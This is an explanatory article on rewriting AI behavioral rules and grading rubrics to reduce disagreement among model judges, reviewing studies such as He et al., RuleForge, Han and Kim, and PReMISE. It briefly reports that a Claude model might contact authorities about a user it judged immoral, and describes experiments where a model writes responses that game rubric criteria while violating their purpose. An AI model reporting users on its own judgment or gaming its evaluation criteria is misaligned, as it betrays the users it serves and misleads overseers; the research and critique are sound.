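Sometimes raters disagree because one rule combines two questions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a defamatory message about a coworker, and the chatbot refuses. One rater may mark harassment because of the request, and another may mark none because of the refusal. Berlin and Swanda therefore split each category into a label for the user's intent and a label for harmful content in the conversation. In this example, the first label is plainly yes and the second is plainly no. The same split might have helped the DICES raters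 who marked a chatbot's response unsafe because of what the user had written. However, raters must make a second judgement for every conversation, and an old label of "harassment" does not show whether the rater was judging intent or content.

Except for a shorter definition, these edits tend to make a rule longer. Cisco's team keeps its ruling on every disagreement it has investigated, which may be manageable when models reread the whole document each time. An owner who relies on human raters should occasionally replace a group of exceptions with a better definition and retest all the old cases, because the new definition may change verdicts that the exceptions had settled.

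## Can a language model rewrite ambiguous rules by itself?

In the revision loops at OpenAI and Cisco, a person decides what a rule should mean. He et al. tried a method in which people see only the finished result. One language model rewrites the rule, another tests each new wording, and the program keeps the wording that causes the least disagreement.

### What the program should minimize

He and colleagues define the best set of rules, C*, as

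C* = arg min over C of [ max over s of D_C(s) + λΩ(C) ].

Here s is a conversation, D_C(s) is the judgement entropy when a panel applies the rules C to s, and Ω(C) is a penalty on undesirable rules, with weight λ. The score for a set of rules is the entropy of the conversation that divides the panel most evenly, plus the weighted penalty. The best set has the lowest score.

The penalty is needed because a useless rule can still get high agreement. For example, a panel would hardly ever disagree about whether a response follows the rule "Your response must contain at least one word". He et al. suggest basing the penalty on how much the text differs from the original, how long it is, or how hard it is to read.

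The worst-case part of the objective is hard to use in practice because almost any rule in ordinary language has some conversation that would split a panel evenly. Nearly every candidate would score the maximum of 1, and the program could not rank them. In their experiments, He and colleagues instead minimized the average entropy over a small set of conversations.

The average and the worst case can favor different wordings. Suppose that under one wording, a panel of 12 splits evenly on one conversation in 100 and is unanimous on the rest, so the average entropy is 0.01 and the worst case is 1. Under a second wording, the panel splits 11–1 on every conversation, so the average and the worst case are both 0.41. The program would keep the first wording, but the stated objective favors the second.

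### One judge with twelve reading strategies

The panel is a single model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which judges every conversation 12 times. Each prompt includes a different strategy for interpreting the rule. He and colleagues adapted the strategies from *Reading Law*, a book on the principles, or canons, that judges use to interpret statutes, by US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia and legal writer Bryan Garner.

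Two of the strategies are general. Under the narrow one, the model applies the ordinary meaning of a rule's words and ignores their purpose, while under the broad one it serves the purpose even if that means departing from the literal text. The other ten are more specific. For example, Sparrow's rule on financial advice does not clearly address the remark that overpaying a mortgage beats keeping cash in savings. Under the "negative implication" strategy, a list is treated as complete, so an exception for questions about investment does not extend to mortgages and the remark probably breaks the rule. Under the "omitted case" strategy, a rule covers only what it states or implies, so the remark may be fine.

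Twelve verdicts from one model are less informative than verdicts from 12 independent raters, because the model has the same blind spots under every strategy. Some strategies also barely apply to some rules. For example, the "consistent usage" strategy gives a repeated word the same meaning throughout, which can hardly matter for "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity", which repeats no words. In such cases the model probably returns the same verdict it would have given without the strategy.

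He and colleagues tested how many strategies they needed by adding them one at a time, always choosing the one that raised entropy most. After the third or fourth, additional strategies barely raised entropy, and some lowered it. The narrow, broad and negative-implication strategies were often the most useful, probably because they lead to the most different readings of a rule.

A more serious problem is that this panel disagrees on different rules than separate models do. The rule that a response must recognize a right to equality had the highest average entropy of all 56 rules, 0.81, when five different models judged it. With Qwen's reading strategies, its entropy never rose above 0.029, which put it among the most stable rules. He and colleagues chose to rewrite the five rules with the highest entropy under Qwen's strategies, but none of these was among the 19 that divided the five models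 most. On two of them, which concern torture and freedom of thought, the separate models were unanimous in more than three-quarters of conversations. Because the program selected rules by how much one model's readings could be made to vary, it passed over the rules that most divided different models.

### The prompt-based loop

For each of the five rules, He and colleagues collected conversations from WildChat with an entropy of at least 0.9, which for 12 verdicts means a split of 8–4 or closer. They drew 20 of these conversations for training and another 20 for development, and kept a separate set of 5,000 ordinary conversations for the final test. The loop then runs as follows:

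1. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, acts as the refiner. It receives the current rule and three contested conversations from the training set, each with its entropy.
2. The refiner writes ten candidate wordings. A temperature of 1 makes them vary.
3. The judge applies every candidate to the development conversations for all five rules, 100 in total, under all 12 strategies. This takes 12,000 verdicts per round.
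4. The program keeps the candidate with the lowest average entropy.
5. The refiner starts again from that wording, for up to ten rounds. The program stops early if a round lowers the average entropy by less than 0.01.

He and colleagues tell their refiner that a conversation was contested, but not which strategies disagreed or why, so it has to guess what went wrong from the conversation and the rule. In Cisco's loop, an agent instead traces each disagreement to a section of the document before proposing a repair.

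Only the refiner's prompt protects the rule's meaning. It requires a revision that keeps the core intent, applies generally and is not verbose. It also requires that the revised rule "Is not to explicitly follow the original rule's contents", which is hard to reconcile with keeping the intent. The selection step then ranks the ten candidates by entropy alone, without the penalty term from the stated objective. If a candidate drops the difficult part of the rule, it may well have the lowest entropy, and the next round will start from it.

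### Training a model to rewrite rules

The other version trains the refiner with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The refiner writes a group of three candidates for each rule, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The refiner sees only the rule and a request to revise it so that different interpretations lead to the same verdict. It sees no contested conversations, so it has to learn from its scores which kinds of wording produce agreement.

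He and colleagues trained some refiners on one rule each, scoring candidates on that rule's 20 development conversations. They trained another on all five rules in turn, using all 100 conversations. Training ran for 100 steps, with a temperature of 0.5, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a batch size of 4 and a weight of 0.05 on a penalty for drifting from the original model. When generating the final wording, the refiner always picked the most likely next word, so it produced one revision per rule.

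The reward for a candidate is

r = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance).

Edit distance counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original into the revision, scaled to between 0 and 1. It is a simple form of the penalty term in the objective.

Suppose one candidate changes "Do not offer financial advice" to "Do not offer personal financial advice". This adds 9 characters, for a total of 38, so the edit distance is about 0.24 if it is divided by the length of the longer text. The other candidate rewrites almost the whole rule and has an edit distance of 0.70. The entropies in this example are invented.

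| Candidate | Average entropy | Edit distance | Reward for agreement | Reward for small edits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One added word | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.680 | 0.2 × 0.76 = 0.152 | 0.832 |
| Almost complete rewrite | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.720 | 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.060 | 0.780 |

The added word scores better even though it leaves more disagreement. With these weights, a rewrite has to lower entropy by 0.025 to offset each extra 0.1 of edit distance.

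Losing the reward for small edits matters little when there is a lot of disagreement to remove. The development conversations for a single rule all start with an entropy of at least 0.9, so an unchanged rule scores at most 0.28, while a completely different text that produced no disagreement would score 0.80. The reward for small edits can therefore break ties between similar candidates, but it cannot prevent the refiner from replacing the rule.

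Edit distance is also a poor measure of meaning. Deleting "not" from "Do not offer financial advice" removes four characters, including a space, and reverses the rule. The reversed rule would receive a reward of 0.97 if the panel agreed on every conversation under it.

### How much the entropy fell

He and colleagues applied the old and new wordings to the 5,000 test conversations, again with Qwen and its 12 strategies. The table shows shortened versions of the rules and the average entropy for each. All five revisions match the output of the refiner trained on all five rules.

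| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect the right to freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include no content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
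| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large reductions, between 72% and 95%. A panel would produce the original 0.413 for overall threats if it split 11–1 on every conversation, or if it split evenly on 41% of them and agreed on the rest. After the revision, one dissenting verdict on about 8% of conversations would account for the whole figure.

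The averages do not show whether the worst case improved. A single even split keeps the worst-case entropy at its maximum of 1, and 5,000 conversations with an average entropy of 0.033 could include up to 165 even splits. With an average of 0.096, they could include up to 480.

The test conversations were new, so the refiner had not just found wordings that suited its development set. But the test used the same judge and strategies as before, so a wording that happens to suit Qwen would do as well as one that is clear to everybody.

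Ordinary conversations may also miss the cases that matter most. In *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, a blog post about the project, Nadeem, He and colleagues discuss reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus model might contact the authorities about a user it judged "egregiously immoral", such as one faking a clinical trial. They suggest that this could be explained by a principle in Anthropic's constitution that prefers responses that are less risky for humanity in the long run. The link is speculative, and the paper acknowledges that causation is hard to establish. But the revised rule on long-term risks would be little help to a developer worried about such behavior, because it instructs the model to "prioritize actions" that reduce those risks and doesn't specify whether reporting a user is such an action.

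### Seven people check the meaning

He et al. asked seven annotators whether each revision had substantially changed the original meaning. They scored a revision 1 if it mostly preserved the meaning, −1 if it changed the meaning significantly, and 0 if they were unsure. A revision passed if most annotators gave it a 1 and its average score was above zero.

The refiner trained on all five rules passed every time, with average scores from 0.43 for the torture rule to 1.00 for the two rules about risks to humanity. But the seven people who scored the torture rule mostly answered 1, so an average of 0.43 means at least one of them saw a significant change. Some published averages are multiples of one-fifth or one-sixth, so it seems not everyone scored every rule.

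Training on a single rule was less reliable. The refiner trained only on the long-term-risk rule rewrote it as a requirement to "prioritize long-term consequences for humanity", with an average score of −0.71. It did worse on that rule than on any of the others.

The prompt-based loop did worst. Most annotators accepted its revision of the privacy rule, but none of its other four revisions passed. One replaced the requirement to reduce long-term risks with a requirement for a safety-promoting "song or rhyme", presumably because the refiner had fitted the rule to a contested conversation about a song. He and colleagues conclude that people need to review the rules at the end of the process.

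The annotators compared the old and new wordings of the rules but did not use them to judge conversations, so there is no evidence that people agree more often under the new wordings.

### Tests with separate models

In the part of the study that used five separate models, He and colleagues left the rules' wording unchanged and told all five models to follow the same reading strategy. They then measured entropy on the five rules that had divided the models most. The best strategy for each rule lowered entropy by 25% to 33%, for example from 0.81 to 0.55 for the equality rule. No single strategy was best for every rule, and a few strategies left entropy as high as before or slightly raised it.

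These reductions are much smaller than those from rewriting, but disagreement among the separate models was harder to reduce. Those models differed in their training, whereas Qwen's judgments differed only because its instructions did. He and colleagues did not report testing the five models on the rewritten rules, which would have shown whether the improvement carried over to other raters. They also did not train a model on labels from the rewritten rules, so the effect on a chatbot's behavior is unknown.

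The paper appeared in *PNAS* in 2026. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the accompanying collection, lists how to refine rules "without resorting to merely consistency" among the open questions.

### Rewriting a whole set of rules

The paper was also limited by revising one rule at a time. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), which has four of the same authors, took up this limitation and found that a model may judge a rule differently when other rules surround it. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the chatbot answered that it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 called the response a violation when given only a rule against regulated advice, but found no violation when given the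 whole set of rules, including that one.

The set contained 57 rules from a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec. Liao and colleagues asked six judge models for one verdict on the whole set and a separate verdict on each rule. A response that breaks any rule breaks the set, so they called a judge inconsistent when its overall verdict did not match the strictest of its separate ones. Judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of 500 conversations with two rules, and on between 40% and 80% with all 57, almost always because they were more lenient when they judged the rules together.

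We should expect some increase, because more rules give a judge more chances to find a violation. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of responses under each rule, independently, it would fail 68% of good responses under at least one of the 57 rules. Liao and colleagues checked whether random errors explained the increase by taking the majority of five repeated verdicts, and the rate hardly changed. But a judge can also be consistently too strict. If it saw only the rule "Be curious", it might fail a good answer to a factual question. In that case, the lenient verdict on the whole set of rules would be better.

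To reduce the inconsistency, Liao and colleagues built RuleForge, a program that pits two language-model agents against each other. The scenario generator writes conversations that are meant to divide the panel, and the program keeps the most ambiguous ones. The rule amender then proposes several revisions of the whole set, which may include new "meta-rules" about how the rules relate to one another. The program keeps the revision with the highest value of

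R = 1 − average entropy − λ × intent penalty.

When the average entropy on the existing conversations is low enough, the generator adds harder ones. Both agents keep a record of their attempts and scores. R still contains an average rather than a maximum, but RuleForge comes closer to the worst-case objective than a fixed sample from WildChat does because the generator keeps searching for difficult cases.

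The intent penalty replaces edit distance. A model compares each revised rule with the original and scores the revision from 0 (merely clarifies) to 4 (absurd). Unlike edit distance, this score should catch a revision that reverses a rule by deleting "not". But the scoring guide gives a 3 to revisions that are more specific than necessary, for example by adding numeric thresholds. This discourages the amender from fixing a vague rule with a cutoff, even where that might be the simplest repair.

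Liao and colleagues ran RuleForge ten times and kept the two sets of rules with the highest final reward. In a test on 500 new conversations, the judge became consistent on 17.8% of them with one set and 21.4% with the other, and became inconsistent on only 4.0%. It was originally inconsistent on about 72% of the conversations, so it probably remained inconsistent on more than half.

Training the judge had a larger effect. Liao and colleagues used GRPO to lower its inconsistency from 70.9% to 37.5% without changing the rules. The same training also made a smaller model more consistent, but mainly because the model started answering that almost every response broke the rules.

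RuleForge still has the problem of relying on a single panel, because one model, Gemma-4-31B, wrote the conversations, amended the rules and judged the results, using the same 12 reading strategies as Qwen. Liao and colleagues left for future work the question of how more consistent judges affect model training.

### Two runs with opposite priorities

Liao and colleagues kept two sets of rules, both with an intent penalty of zero, but the sets differ in what takes priority when rules conflict. In the first, the user's explicit instructions come first, followed by the safety and legal rules. In the second, the safety and legal rules override everything else. Taken literally, the first set would let a user's instruction override the rule against sexual content involving minors.

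Liao and colleagues consider both versions valid interpretations of the original, because they had removed OpenAI's order of priority before the experiment. They add that the rules' designers should set the order, and that people should check anything RuleForge produces. A meta-rule in either direction can make verdicts more consistent, so rewarding agreement does not steer a program toward the safer one.

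The two runs also treated the rule on regulated advice differently. One version bans "regulated professional advice" and lists financial advice as an example, but does not define advice. The other requires the model to refuse requests for "personalized legal, medical, or financial advice", which is close to the narrow reading of "advice" that allows a general remark about index funds. A developer who used RuleForge without checking would have adopted the narrow reading or left the question open, depending on which run scored better.

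A rule's owner could look for such changes with a prompt that Dong and colleagues use to generate test cases. They give a language model two versions of a policy and ask for three short, realistic scenarios that comply with one version but violate the other. Running the prompt on the old and new wordings in both directions would show what the revision newly allows and forbids. Someone who overlooks the word "personalized" in a list of 57 rules would probably notice a scenario in which the model may now recommend index funds to the public.

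A program can also aim to reproduce the annotations that guidelines were written to produce, rather than aim for agreement. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) takes this approach, treating a language model like a new human annotator who joins a project late. The model labels documents according to the existing guidelines, an evaluation step measures its performance, and a moderation step refines the guidelines before the next round. For behavioral rules, this would mean comparing the judge's verdicts with a golden set, so that a wording that led all 12 reading strategies to the same wrong verdict would get no credit. The owner would first have to decide the contested cases, which He and colleagues' method leaves until after the rewriting.

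## Does more agreement mean a better rule?

A developer wants raters to apply a rule as its owner meant it. Less disagreement after a revision is evidence that they do only if raters who converge tend to converge on the owner's meaning. People who revise rules often count less disagreement as a success because they assume the old wording caused the disagreement and infer that the new wording is clearer. It may well be, but raters could still be applying a different rule from the one the owner had in mind.

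Disagreement sets a minimum on how many labels are wrong. If the owner has a definite verdict for every response and two raters give opposite labels, one of them is wrong. So when pairs of raters disagree on 30% of responses, at least 15% of their labels must be wrong. When they disagree on only 2%, the minimum drops to 1%, but the true figure could be as high as 99%, because raters who agree can both be wrong.

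Suppose the owner of Sparrow's rule on financial advice meant it broadly enough to prohibit the response "For most people in their thirties, an index fund beats picking shares". Under the old wording, two of five raters call the response a violation. Someone then changes the rule to "Do not offer personal financial advice", and all five raters let the response pass. The new wording reduces the judgement entropy from 0.97 bits to zero, but it also reduces the share of correct labels from 40% to zero.

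Statisticians call agreement between raters reliability, and they call a measurement valid if it measures what it is supposed to. In this example, the edit made the raters agree perfectly, but it also made their labels completely invalid.

### How a rule can gain agreement and lose its meaning

A rule that no response can break gets perfect agreement. Agreement statistics also cannot distinguish a rule from its opposite. If someone adds "not" to "Your response must respect everyone's privacy", raters who apply both versions literally will reverse all their yes/no labels. This leaves raw agreement, kappa, alpha and entropy unchanged, so a program that selects wordings by agreement would rank the two versions equally. He and colleagues seem to have anticipated this in one of their two methods for rewriting rules by program, where the prompt forbids "a simple negation of the original rule".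 The prompt for their other method does not forbid it.

A subtler change happened to one of the rules they rewrote. The original required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery, cruelty and degrading treatment. The new version requires only that a response "must not promote or condone" them. This is the revision that cut the rule's average entropy on the test conversations by 90%. (One passage of the paper describes the change in the opposite direction, as though the ban came first and a duty to oppose torture replaced it. But the paper prints the duty as the original both in its full list of rules and beside the revision, so the printed wordings are the ones to follow.)

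A recipe for chocolate cake could split judges under the original torture rule, like the soup recipe under the equality rule, because it does nothing to discourage torture but does no harm either. Under the new version, all the judges should pass it, since it plainly doesn't condone torture. Most chatbot conversations have about as little to do with torture, so much of the new agreement probably comes from the rule requiring less.

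The new rule is arguably better for the cake recipe, because few developers want recipes that denounce torture. But it drops the duty to discourage cruelty, which matters in other cases. Suppose a user mentions that they punish their dog by withholding water, and asks for a training schedule. A response that supplies the schedule and ignores the cruelty may not promote or condone it, but it fails to discourage it. The developer could resolve the recipe case and keep the duty by writing, "If a user describes or plans cruelty, discourage it. Never promote or condone it."

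The seven people who checked whether the rewritten rules kept their meaning noticed some of this shift. They scored several rewordings of the torture rule on a scale from −1 (the meaning changed) to 1 (the meaning mostly survived):

| What the reworded rule requires | Average score for meaning |
|---|---|
| "explicitly condemn and firmly oppose" torture | 1.00 |
| "unequivocally condemn and prohibit" torture | 1.00 and 0.86 |
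| "not promote or condone" torture | 0.43 |
| "not encourage, condone, or express approval of" torture | 0.29 |
| "explicitly condemn and actively discourage" torture, and offer support to those affected | −0.14 |

Two programs independently produced the second wording, word for word, and the annotators scored the two copies slightly differently, so small differences in score mean little. But the first two wordings, which kept the duty and added little to it, scored much higher than the bans. The last wording also kept the duty but added a demand to support victims, and it scored lowest. The ban in the third row passed the majority check, while the nearly identical ban below it failed. Of the four rewordings that passed, He and colleagues chose the one with the lowest entropy, which also had the lowest score for meaning.

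One of the revised rules about risks to humanity requires a response to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". Many ordinary responses, such as a cake recipe, hardly do this. The rule's near-zero entropy could mean that the judges passed nearly every response or that they failed nearly every one. A developer needs to know which, because a rule that forbids most ordinary responses is useless for training. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that a revised rule matches the rulemaker's intent.

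### What happened when Han and Kim rewrote the contested clauses

Han and Kim tested whether edits that make model judges agree with one another also bring their judgments closer to people's. Their three datasets already had human ratings. In SummEval, three experts had rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They used a sample of the physicians' verdicts from HealthBench. In USR, three annotators had rated chatbot replies in conversations about supplied facts.

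The panel consisted of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The procedure was as follows:

1. An editor model, also Claude Opus 5.5, split each scoring guide into short clauses. HealthBench's 34 criteria stayed as they were, which made 75 clauses in total.
2. The five judges applied every clause to a fifth of the material and gave brief reasons for their verdicts.
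3. The editor rewrote the clauses with the most disagreement, up to five for each quality and never more than half of them. It saw the cases that had split the judges and the judges' reasons. Where the material allowed, the new clause came with examples that all five judges had passed or failed.
4. The judges scored the other four-fifths of the material with the old and new guides.

The procedure used no human ratings until the final comparison. Rewriting any clause and adding examples might raise agreement, so Han and Kim also needed to check whether the choice of clauses mattered. The editor had rewritten 23 clauses, so for a control version the same editor followed the same instructions to rewrite 23 others, picked at random.

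The table shows the changes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Dataset | Alpha, compared with the original guide | Alpha, compared with the control | Agreement with people, compared with the original guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
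| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, rewriting clauses chosen using the judges' disagreement made the judges agree more, while rewriting random clauses left alpha at 0.572, almost the same as the original 0.577. Disagreement was therefore a good guide to which clauses the judges read differently.

The edits did not detectably change the judges' agreement with the experts. Han and Kim measured this agreement on SummEval with Kendall's tau, which is based on how often two rankings put the same summary first in a pair. Tau is 1 if they always do and −1 if they never do. With the original guide it was about 0.50, so the judges' average score and the experts' average score ordered roughly three pairs in four the same way, ignoring ties. Even at the favorable end of the interval for the change in tau, +0.021, the edits would have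 put only about one more pair in 100 into the experts' order.

Neither of the other datasets met the standard Han and Kim set in advance, a rise in alpha of at least 0.05 with an interval that excludes zero. The drop in agreement with physicians on HealthBench could be due to chance once the analysis accounts for the nine comparisons they made. HealthBench was also a weak test because the editor changed only five of the 34 criteria, and these applied to 15% of the test cases. Alpha on those cases would have had to rise by very roughly 0.33 to raise the overall figure by 0.05.

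On all three datasets, the control versions agreed slightly better with people than the versions with rewritten contested clauses did. The largest difference was 0.022, on SummEval. The intervals for all three differences include zero, though the SummEval interval only barely does. Han and Kim conclude that developers should not make agreement between judges their only objective when repairing a guide.

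Splitting the guide into a list of clauses may have caused some of the drop in expert agreement. On SummEval, the list alone lowered tau from 0.501 to 0.480, though this could be chance. Compared with the list, rewriting the contested clauses raised alpha by 0.090 and tau by 0.014, while rewriting random clauses raised alpha by 0.016 and tau by 0.036. The contested edits may therefore have improved expert agreement a little, but the random edits seem to have improved it at least as much.

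Also, only some of the judges became more consistent. When Han and Kim repeated the SummEval scoring with the new guide, the two smaller models from OpenAI and Google gave conflicting scores less often, but Opus and Sonnet did so more often. For Opus, the rate rose from 8.6% of repeated scores to 11.3%.

The editor could detect that the judges read "relevance" in different ways, and it could write a clause that all of them would read the same way. But it could not determine which reading the experts had used, so it had to guess which one to keep.

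In preliminary checks, Han and Kim found an error that two judges shared. A response meets one HealthBench criterion only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. They wrote a test response made up entirely of follow-up questions, and both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna passed it. Haiku's explanation was correct that the response asked such questions and should fail, but its recorded verdict was that the response met the criterion. This criterion was not among the five with the most disagreement, so the editor never rewrote it.

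The experiment is limited as evidence about behavioral rules. Most of the ratings concern quality, such as how coherent a summary is, and people can reasonably differ about that. The average opinion of three annotators can also differ from what a rule's owner intended. If the experts misread the SummEval guide, judges who moved closer to the guide's intended meaning would have moved away from the experts. HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria are more like behavioral rules, but few of them changed. The editor also belonged to the same model family as three of the five judges, which may have made its wording especially easy for them to agree on.

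### Judges that agree with one another but not with people

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found a similar gap without editing any rules. Three people and five model judges had each scored the same 1,182 chatbot answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. They calculated the average correlation between two model judges, between two people, and between a model judge and a person.

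| What they scored | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Whether the answer contained fabrications | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Whether the answer met the task's checkable requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

For the first two questions, the judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but they agreed less well with people. Their agreement with people was 58% of the agreement between people for acceptable language and 66% for fabrications, compared with 88% for the question with checkable requirements. A developer therefore couldn't tell from the judges' agreement with one another whether they could replace people.

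This suggests that model judges will apply a rule more reliably if it depends on things they can check. For example, "Do not name a specific investment product" is easier to check than "Do not offer financial advice". But it is also much narrower, so the owner may gain agreement between model judges and people by giving up part of the rule's purpose. The evidence also comes from a single checkable question, which may differ from the others in ways unrelated to checking.

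Larger panels helped, but only up to a point. For acceptable language, one judge's correlation with the average of two people was about 0.25, and five judges together reached about 0.38. The researchers extrapolate that an unlimited panel of such judges would reach about 0.40, slightly below the 0.43 for a third person. In a separate set of health questions, Mukherjee and colleagues list affordability, access to care and emotional framing among the matters on which the models and the people diverged.

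They also warn that judges can appear to outperform humans when they are compared with an average of several people's ratings. An average is less noisy than one person's ratings, so it is easier to agree with. On the question with checkable requirements, the judges' correlation was 0.418 with individual people but 0.519 with the average of three. The correlation between individual people was 0.474, so comparing it with 0.519 would wrongly suggest that the judges had done better than humans.

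Some edits to a scoring guide bring a model's ratings closer to people's. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B several versions of the guides that people had used to score student essays and chatbot answers to instructions. Both models are old now, so the effect sizes may not carry over to newer ones.

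The largest improvement came from asking one question at a time. When GPT-4o answered a list of yes-or-no questions about a chatbot's answer all at once, its scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.167 with human scores. When it answered each question separately, tau rose to 0.464. When the questions came together, the models' answers leaned heavily toward "yes". For the essays, adding background and three scored examples usually helped GPT-4o further. On word choice in one set of essays, these additions raised tau from 0.452 with separate questions alone to 0.554.

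Complicated scoring guides seemed to reduce agreement between GPT-4o and people. GPT-4o's overall scores matched people's least well on the essay task whose guide combined the most interlocking criteria, though the essays also differed between tasks.

On that set of essays, the same additions made Llama's detailed scores more consistent with its own overall scores (tau rose from 0.685 to 0.711) but lowered its agreement with people about word choice from 0.547 to 0.507. A developer who measured only consistency would have kept the additions.

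### Testing a revision against what its owner meant

The most direct way to check whether a revision improved the rule is to test it on a golden set, part of which is withheld from the editor. Before anyone rewrites the rule, the owner decides the correct verdict for a sample of responses, then uses some of them to guide the edits and withholds the rest. After the revision, new raters judge the withheld responses under the old and new wordings, and the developer counts how many verdicts match the owner's under each.

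The sample should include ordinary responses as well as disputed ones. For the torture rule, it should have both cake recipes and replies to users who mention mistreating an animal. The recipes would show whether the rule demands too much, and the replies about mistreatment would show whether it demands too little. Two people who share responsibility for a rule should label the sample separately at first, because if they disagree, the rule has no settled meaning for raters to converge on.

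The golden set has to be fairly large. Suppose raters label each of 200 responses once, and the new wording makes 15 wrong labels right and 5 right labels wrong. Accuracy rises by five percentage points. If the wording made no real difference, the 20 changed labels would split at least this unevenly about 4% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. With 60 responses and similar rates, the new wording might correct five labels and spoil two, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 45% of the time. It helps to report the number of labels corrected and the number spoiled, since the spoiled labels may all come from one kind of case that the edit made harder to label correctly.

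Control edits can test separately whether the diagnosis was right. A developer who rewrites the ten most disputed clauses can ask the same editor to rewrite ten undisputed ones in the same way. If agreement with the golden set rises equally in both versions, the benefit came from something like added examples or tidier prose, and the search for disputed clauses contributed little. Cisco's comparison of short and long moderation documents had no such control. Cost need not be an obstacle when the raters are models. Han and Kim paid about $237 for all of their nearly 130,000 evaluation calls.

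A developer can also test a criterion by trying to game it. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) had one model write responses designed to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. A second model scored each response, and a third, which did not see the score, judged whether the response violated the purpose. With the original criteria, 46.4% of the attempts succeeded.

The researchers then had a model revise the criteria using a fixed list of repairs. One repair limits when a criterion applies, much as "If a user describes or plans cruelty" limits the duty to discourage it. Others specify what the judge should not reward or give examples of responses that should fail. The attacks' success rate fell to 36.0%, but alpha hardly moved, from 0.531 to 0.519, so agreement statistics would not have shown the improvement. The rates are approximate because human annotators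 confirmed only about 73% of the violations that the third model reported.

### Repairs that start from human judgement

Roy and colleagues also used human data to choose the criteria. They started with pairs of responses for which people had already picked the better one. A model listed 5 to 15 differences between the responses in each pair, and a program merged thousands of these into 20 reusable criteria. At first, the program favored differences that came up often. Responses often differ in length, for example, but if people prefer the longer one only half the time, a length criterion doesn't help predict their preferences.

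The repair kept only criteria on which the preferred response usually scored higher. Judges who used the repaired set picked the same response as people in 68.6% of new pairs, up from 65.0%, but agreement between judges fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.499. Han and Kim's edits to SummEval, by contrast, raised agreement between judges with no detectable gain in agreement with people.

The same thing happened when Roy and colleagues compared criteria from different methods. The set with the lowest agreement between judges (0.319) came from an earlier method, Auto-Rubric, and predicted human preferences best, with 68.7% accuracy. The set with the highest agreement (0.582) was 68.2% accurate. The accuracies are close, but the agreement figures are far apart and would not have helped a developer choose between the two sets.

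Preference data doesn't show whether a response complies with a behavioral rule. People may prefer a chatbot that says "Index fund" to one that declines to choose, but a company may still want to forbid that answer. Roy and colleagues explicitly exclude safety requirements and hard policy limits, which are supposed to override preferences. A rule's owner could adapt the method by asking "Which response complies with this rule?" instead of "Which response is better?" and answering it personally or with trained deputies.

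Written comments carry more information than a choice between two responses, because they can include a reason. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki et al., 2026) describes a method that learns criteria from experts' comments on particular passages of a document. A model drafts criteria from these comments, then uses the criteria to predict what the expert would write about a given passage. A judge model compares the prediction with the real comment, and another step revises the criteria that led to the mistakes. After ten rounds, the researchers keep the version that did best on a separate set of documents and test it on documents not used earlier.

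On a scale from 0 to 10, the predictions averaged 2.90 without criteria, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 after repeated revision. Most of the improvement came from writing the criteria, and revising them added relatively little.

The average also hides a large difference between kinds of comments. In seven of the nine tasks, a language model had written the comments from an existing list of criteria, which the method could then rediscover. The most striking gain, from 1.18 to 7.43 on cybersecurity documents, was in one of these tasks. The two tasks with naturally occurring comments showed smaller gains, from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. People who comment on real drafts may follow criteria that are less consistent or harder to put into words. A model also did all the scoring, and Yoshida and colleagues say that someone should still check its scores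 against human judgement.

The equivalent for a behavioral rule would be a file of the owner's comments on past cases, such as "This counts as advice because the user gave her age." That file would give an editor some evidence of which reading the owner holds, and Han and Kim's editor had no such evidence. Han and Kim recommend something similar. They suggest using disagreement to find the ambiguous clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. The owner should also comment on some responses that raters agreed about, because a mistake that every rater makes, such as passing a response for asking the questions a criterion forbids, won't appear among the disputed cases.

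## When is rewriting the wrong repair?

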